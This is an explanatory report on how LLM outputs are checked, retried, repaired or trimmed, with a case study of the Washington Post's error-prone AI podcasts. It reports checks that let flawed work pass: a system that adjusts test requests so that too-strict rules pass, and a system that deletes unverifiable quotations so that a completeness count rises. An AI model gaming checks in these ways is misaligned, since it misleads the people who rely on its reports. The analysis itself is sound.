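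The system also runs each rule on test requests, but it adjusts some of them to fit the rule. If a request is expected to succeed but doesn't mention a detail the rule requires, the system adds that detail. Suppose the model wrongly restricts nurses to seeing records during night shifts. The system would put the nurse in the test request on a night shift, and the rule would pass. A test adjusted this way cannot detect that a rule is too strict.

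The system also declined to write code for 166 of 372 sentences because it could not identify who was allowed to do what to which resource. The dataset's annotations listed all three for every sentence, so many of these were probably false rejects. Of the 206 sentences it accepted, about 187 led to rules that passed every check. When the system stops, it reports what is missing to an administrator, which is more useful than silence because the administrator can supply the missing information.

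### Retrying or editing only the faulty part

A blind retry discards everything that was right in the failed output, which matters most for long tasks. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps and a test rejects half of the attempts at each step. A system that started over after any failure would almost never finish, since its chance of passing all 100 steps in one run is 0.5¹⁰⁰. Keeping each accepted step and retrying only the failed one would take about two attempts per step, or about 200 in total.

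The test has to be very accurate for this to work, because later steps build on whatever it accepts. If each step gets up to 12 attempts and one in every 5,000 accepted steps is wrong, the whole task is correct at least 95.6% of the time. If one in 100 accepted steps is wrong and later steps never correct an error, the figure drops to about 36%.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) applied small edits to reading passages that had to suit a given school grade. Ordinary code calculates a passage's difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. If the passage is too hard or too easy, a model replaces words, restructures sentences, or both. The system keeps the edit only if it preserves enough of the content and brings the passage closer to the target difficulty.

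A single prompt hit the target for 21% to 32% of passages, depending on the model. Editing hit it for 92.5% to 98.8%, in fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison is not exact, because the single prompt was used to write new passages, while editing started from existing ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured success with the same formula that guided the edits. They did not ask readers whether the passages had become easier or harder.

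Editing suited this task because the models consistently erred in the same direction. At the two hardest levels, their first attempts were about nine to 12 school grades too difficult. A retry without feedback would probably have missed in the same way, but the editor could use the test result to see which way to adjust the text.

To stop the model from making a passage easier by deleting facts, the system calculates a fidelity score:

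fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

Each term is a share from 0 to 1. The minimum score is 0.72, or 0.85 for some kinds of edit. With a minimum of 0.72, an edit could delete four of a passage's five numbers and still pass, since 1 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.72. The average score of 0.92 to 0.93 suggests such large losses were rare. But the score cannot detect altered facts. Zhou and colleagues point out that an edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" keeps the number and passes.

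### Correcting single fields in PromptPort

Some repairs need no further call to the model that wrote the output. In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) studied models that extract six details, such as the camera, lens and shutter speed, from a description of a photograph. The output must be JSON, and a strict test rejects it if the model adds a sentence of explanation or puts the JSON in a code block, even when every detail is right.

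PromptPort first repairs the format with ordinary code, which removes the surrounding text, corrects small errors such as stray commas, and standardises names and units. A small trained model then estimates how likely each extracted value is to be right. If a value looks doubtful, PromptPort can take a better one from another model's output. If no model has produced a convincing value, it leaves the field blank.

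Kotte measured the results on 37,346 descriptions with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of right values that the system finds. A perfect score is 1:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, strict format test | 0.685 |
| Best single model, after format repair | 0.745 |
| Choosing each field from six models | 0.890 |
| Always choosing the best available value | 0.896 |

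Format repair alone recovered answers that the strict test would have rejected for reasons unrelated to their content. Choosing among six models produced the larger gain, but it requires six outputs for every description. The choice also depended on comparing each value with the description. When Kotte hid the description from the checking model, the score fell to 0.695.

PromptPort left 8.7% of fields blank, and Kotte reports that 91.3% of these blanks avoided an error. In 1,000 records with 6,000 fields, about 522 fields would be blank, of which 477 would avoid an error and 45 would remove a correct value. A gate that withheld every record with a doubtful field would lose far more correct values, because it would also withhold the record's other fields. If doubtful fields occurred independently, it would withhold about 42% of the records.

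A blank field can also mislead, because readers cannot tell why it is blank. The models leave a field blank when the description does not mention that detail, and PromptPort leaves it blank when it rates no answer as reliable enough. The difference hardly matters for camera settings, but Kotte also suggests using PromptPort for medication doses, where "no dose given" and "dose uncertain" call for different actions. A separate label for uncertain fields would let readers distinguish the two cases.

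Replacing values is riskier than blanking them. PromptPort replaced 23.4% of fields, and 12.8% of the replacements were wrong, which is about 180 wrong fields per 1,000 records. The finished records don't show which values were replaced.

### What a trimmed output loses

Deleting a doubtful part of an output is safe only if the rest does not depend on it. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, Wang (2026) had a small language model write 544 feedback messages on students' failed programs. Each message was supposed to contain an observation, a next step and a question for the student to check, and could also quote the relevant line of code. An automatic check compared each quotation with the material the model had received.

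Only 16 of the 544 messages contained an exact match. The system gave the model one chance to repair each of the other 528, but afterwards still only 16 messages had a verified quotation. The system then deleted unverifiable references from 484 messages. This left 519 messages that counted as complete, up from about 475 before the repair, and 25 that went to a person for review.

The count of 519 complete messages out of 544 does not measure whether the advice was right. A complete message did not have to include a quotation, so the system could delete nearly all the quotations without affecting the count. Wang did not test these messages on students or have people rate them.

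Suppose a student receives the message, "Your loop never stops, because the line `while count > 0` never changes the count." If the student's program has no such line, the check deletes the quotation and leaves only the claim that the loop never stops. The student would have seen from the false quotation that something was wrong with the advice. The remaining claim may be just as false, but it looks cautious and is harder to check.

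In this case, the system should delete both the claim and its quotation or withhold the whole message. At ICLR, by contrast, each item of feedback concerned a separate comment, so deleting one item would usually have left the others intact.

Wang does not report how many of the 484 references differed from the student's code by only a space or two. A more tolerant search could have corrected and kept those references.

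### Choosing a response

The best response depends mainly on whether the model would make the same mistake again and whether the rest of the output is usable without the faulty part:

| Failure | Suitable response | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The fault comes and goes between attempts | Blind retry | Whether second attempts pass as often as first ones |
| The model repeats a fault that it can correct when told | Informed retry | Whether the outputs that now pass are good |
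| The content is right but the format is wrong | Repair by ordinary code | Whether the repair changed the content |
| One part is faulty and nothing else depends on it | Delete that part | Whether readers can tell that something is missing |
| The model lacks information or ability | Stop and ask a person | Whether a better request would have succeeded |
| The test rejects good outputs | Correct the test | Whether it now accepts more bad ones |

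Format repair usually comes first because it takes almost no compute and cannot introduce a new claim if it changes only the layout. Before running further attempts, a team should read some of the rejected outputs. If most of them are good, the problem is in the test, and neither an error message nor a retry will fix it.

A team that can't tell whether a fault is random or systematic can compare both kinds of retry by randomly assigning failed outputs to a blind or an informed retry and having people label the outputs that pass. It would need about 390 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. ICLR reran at least 829 reviews, which would have been enough for both groups.

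The choice also depends on what happens when the last attempt fails. If a summary is still ten words too long, the system can release it and log the failure, as Suggest allows. It should never release an access rule that lacks its ownership condition, because that rule would open every record to every user.

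## The Washington Post's AI podcasts, tested but not held back

On 10 December 2025, the Washington Post added AI-generated podcasts to its mobile app, although its own testers had judged most of the trial scripts unfit to publish. In each episode of the feature, "Your Personal Podcast", two AI hosts take turns summarising about four news stories, which the app picks using the listener's reading history and chosen topics, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Episodes last four to eight minutes, and listeners can change the topics, the length and the hosts.

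### Three rounds of tests

Before the launch, testers gave each script a pass or a fail, which for the newsroom meant publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% of scripts failed across three rounds, according to the company's internal review, which Tani (2025) quotes in *‘Iterate through’*, an article for the news site Semafor. Tani does not report how many scripts the testers read or the result of each round, so the range does not show whether the scripts improved.

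The company wanted as complete a list of problems as possible, so it told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. The reviewers concluded that more small changes to the prompt would probably not help much and could add risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcasts, labeled as a work in progress that could contain errors, and proposed working with the newsroom on the remaining problems.

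### What went wrong after the launch

Post staff found mistakes within 48 hours. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, lists mispronunciations, quotes that the hosts invented or credited to the wrong person, and commentary that was not in the articles. The hosts sometimes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. Darcy (2025), in *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’*, adds that reporters and editors flagged plain factual errors. These accounts come from staff who noticed something wrong, so they cannot show what share of live episodes had a serious fault.

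Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wanted the paper to pull the tool immediately, and some in the newsroom said a journalist who made such mistakes could be fired. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025) quotes a statement to NPR in which the union asked why the Post, which corrects its articles when they are wrong, would support a technology held to a lower standard.

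Some on the product side considered the errors a normal part of releasing a feature still in testing. A spokesperson said that the podcasts were in beta, meaning an unfinished version that users try out, and that the Post fully launches a product only if it succeeds with customers. Before the launch, Vineet Khosla, the chief technology officer, told Morrissey in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy* that people in technology can live with getting something slightly wrong, while people in media often see it as the end of the world.

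After the test results came out, TheWrap reported in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* that the Post was keeping the podcasts running. In January 2026, Arc XP, the Post's software business, defended the general approach in *How The Washington Post Is Reinventing Media for an AI-First, Audience-Driven Future*, arguing that AI makes reporting more accessible and does not replace it. The podcasts were still an experiment in May 2026, according to the episode description for *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), MIT Sloan Management Review's interview with Khosla. The description does not mention whether the error rate had fallen.

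### Did anything check each episode?

The three rounds of tests estimated how often the system wrote bad scripts. They could not stop individual bad scripts from reaching listeners after launch, as an output gate is meant to do.

Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, told Chappell that one language model turns an article into a short audio script and a second model automatically vets each script for accuracy. The system then stitches the final script together, and a synthetic voice reads it. Chappell's article does not explain what happened when the second model found a mistake. The system may have withheld the script, written a new one, corrected the error as the critic did at ICLR, or only recorded it. The published accounts therefore do not establish that scripts were held back when they failed the check.

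Digiday also mentions an internal algorithm that scored the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, tone and how engaging it was. The mention comes in a passage about refining the product before launch, and nothing there indicates that a low score could block a live episode.

It is also unclear whether the human testers read the scripts before or after the second model checked them. If they read them after, they rejected at least two-thirds of the scripts the model had passed. In either case, invented quotes reached listeners, so the automatic check missed them or did not stop them.

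A gate for these podcasts would have had one advantage over a gate for most AI writing, because every script summarises an article that the Post already has. Different tests would suit the different errors:

| Error | Test that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Invented quote | Ordinary code that searches the article for the quoted words |
| Real quote, wrong speaker | A model that compares the speaker in the script and the article |
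| A source's opinion presented as the paper's | A model or an editor, asked whose opinion each one is |
| Mispronounced name | A check of the finished audio |

The search for quotes would take little compute, but it would miss a host's paraphrase of something nobody said. No test of the script can catch a mispronunciation, because the audio is generated only after the script is vetted.

### What a gate would have cost

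At ICLR, about 96% of the feedback passed within two attempts, so withholding the rest cost little. The Post's scripts passed only 16% to 32% of the time. If attempts were independent, one retry would have raised that to between 29% and 54%:

1 − 0.84² = 0.29 and 1 − 0.68² = 0.54

A gate with the testers' standards would then have withheld 46% to 71% of episodes. Getting 90% of episodes through would have taken six attempts per episode at the higher pass rate and 14 at the lower one.

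The testers' instructions make this loss look larger than it need have been. They failed doubtful scripts as a precaution, and a gate could have let some of those through. On the other hand, retries probably would not have been independent, since an article with many speakers who contradict each other stays hard to summarise on the second attempt. The review's doubts about further prompt changes also suggest that many of the faults were persistent. The range of possible losses is wide:

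| Assumption | Withheld after one retry |
|---|---|
| Testers' verdicts, independent attempts | 46–71% |
| Half of the failures were only doubtful and a gate would pass them; independent attempts | 12–18% |
| Testers' verdicts, and the same scripts fail every time | 68–84% |

The loss also depends on what the testers meant by a script. In Chappell's account, the word covers both the summary of one article and the assembled episode, and Tani does not specify which the testers rated. Suppose they rated whole episodes of four stories, one bad story was enough to fail an episode, and stories failed independently. Then 63% to 75% of the stories were good, since 0.63⁴ is about 0.16 and 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. A gate that tested each story and retried it once would have withheld only 6% to 14% of them, and the app could have replaced those with others.

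If the testers rated single stories, the loss would have been much worse. Even with a retry for each story, all four would have passed in only 1% to 8% of episodes. The app could have dropped the failed stories and still posted something for most listeners, but an average episode would have had one or two stories left.

These calculations assume a gate that always agrees with the testers, which an automatic test would not. If the test passed 95% of good scripts and 20% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, 31% of the posted scripts would be bad when 32% of all scripts were good, and more than half would be bad when 16% were good. To keep the bad share of posted scripts to 5%, the test could pass at most 2.4% of bad scripts in the first case and 1% in the second.

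The Post was well placed to check whether its second model was that accurate, because three rounds of testing had produced scripts with human verdicts. It could have run the model on those scripts and counted how many it accepted that people had rejected. Someone would first have had to separate the clear failures from those rejected as a precaution, and the count would be a fair measure only if nobody had used the scripts to tune the model.

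### Releasing with a warning

The Post used a label to warn listeners that the podcast could contain errors, and a note in the app to advise them to "verify information" against the source material. A warning lets every episode through, good or bad, and does not help listeners tell which is which.

Whether posting every episode is reasonable depends on how harmful the bad ones are. If 32% of scripts are good, posting them all does more good than harm only if the harm from a bad script is less than about half the benefit of a good one. If 16% are good, the harm must be less than about a fifth of the benefit. A script that failed for an awkward sentence may well meet that condition, but one that invents a quote from a named person almost certainly does not. The published failure rates do not separate these two kinds of failure.

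The product team could fairly argue that the testers were looking for faults and that their failure rate was never meant to estimate how many episodes would mislead someone. It could also argue that internal tests cannot show whether people want such a podcast. A senior product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalisation. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, disagreed and told Tani that people worry personalised news will make them miss important stories. Releasing the podcast was one way to find out who was right about the Post's audience. A gate that withheld half the episodes would have made the experiment hard to interpret, because listeners do not form a habit around a podcast that often fails to appear.

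The Post made the podcast available to all registered users of its app, placed it near the top of the screen, and planned to promote it with notifications. Kattleman told Digiday that the team would measure success by how often listeners came back and how much they engaged. Neither measure detects errors, because a listener who believes an invented quote has no reason to stop listening.

The newsroom could also argue that listeners can't easily check what they hear. ICLR's reviewers had read the paper that the AI feedback was about, and they could ignore bad advice. The Post designed its podcast partly for people on the move, many of whom will not have read the articles. Errors are also harder to correct in a podcast. The Post can add a note to an article for later readers, but a personalised episode may have had only one listener, who is unlikely to play it again.

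### Delay, a narrower product or human editors

The newsroom's critics had a strong case for delay, but waiting would have helped only if the team used the time to change more than the wording of the prompt. The team had already spent about six months on the project, and in its own review it expected little from further small changes. It could have tried two larger changes, the quote search and a measured test of the second model, without exposing listeners to errors.

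The Post could have released a narrower product sooner. It already offered AI-voiced versions of its articles, which can mispronounce a name but don't need a model to write new text. It could have let listeners assemble a playlist of those, or allowed summaries but banned direct quotes and banter between the hosts. Listeners would have lost much of the casual conversation meant to attract a younger audience. The Post could also have offered the full version first to a few hundred volunteers, which would have given the product team its evidence about listening habits while far fewer people heard the mistakes.

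Human editing would have dealt with the widest range of errors, but the time it takes depends on whether listeners share scripts. If an editor needed five minutes to compare a summary with its article, and the Post summarised 50 articles a day for all listeners, checking the summaries would take about four hours a day. If each summary came in three lengths and three styles, making nine versions, checking them would take nearly 38 hours, or about five editors working full days. If the system wrote four new summaries for each of 10,000 listeners, checking them would take more than 3,300 hours a day, so the Post would have to make the podcast less personal before people could edit it.

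The Post soon had fewer people who could do such work. CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026) reported that the paper announced cuts in every newsroom department in February 2026. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* reported that more than 300 of 800 newsroom staff were lost and described the audio department as "all but eliminated". *Post Reports*, the paper's main podcast made by journalists, had a monthly audience of almost half a million people when it ended. The cuts came after the AI podcasts launched, so they do not explain the decision to release them without editors, but they made editors harder to add later.
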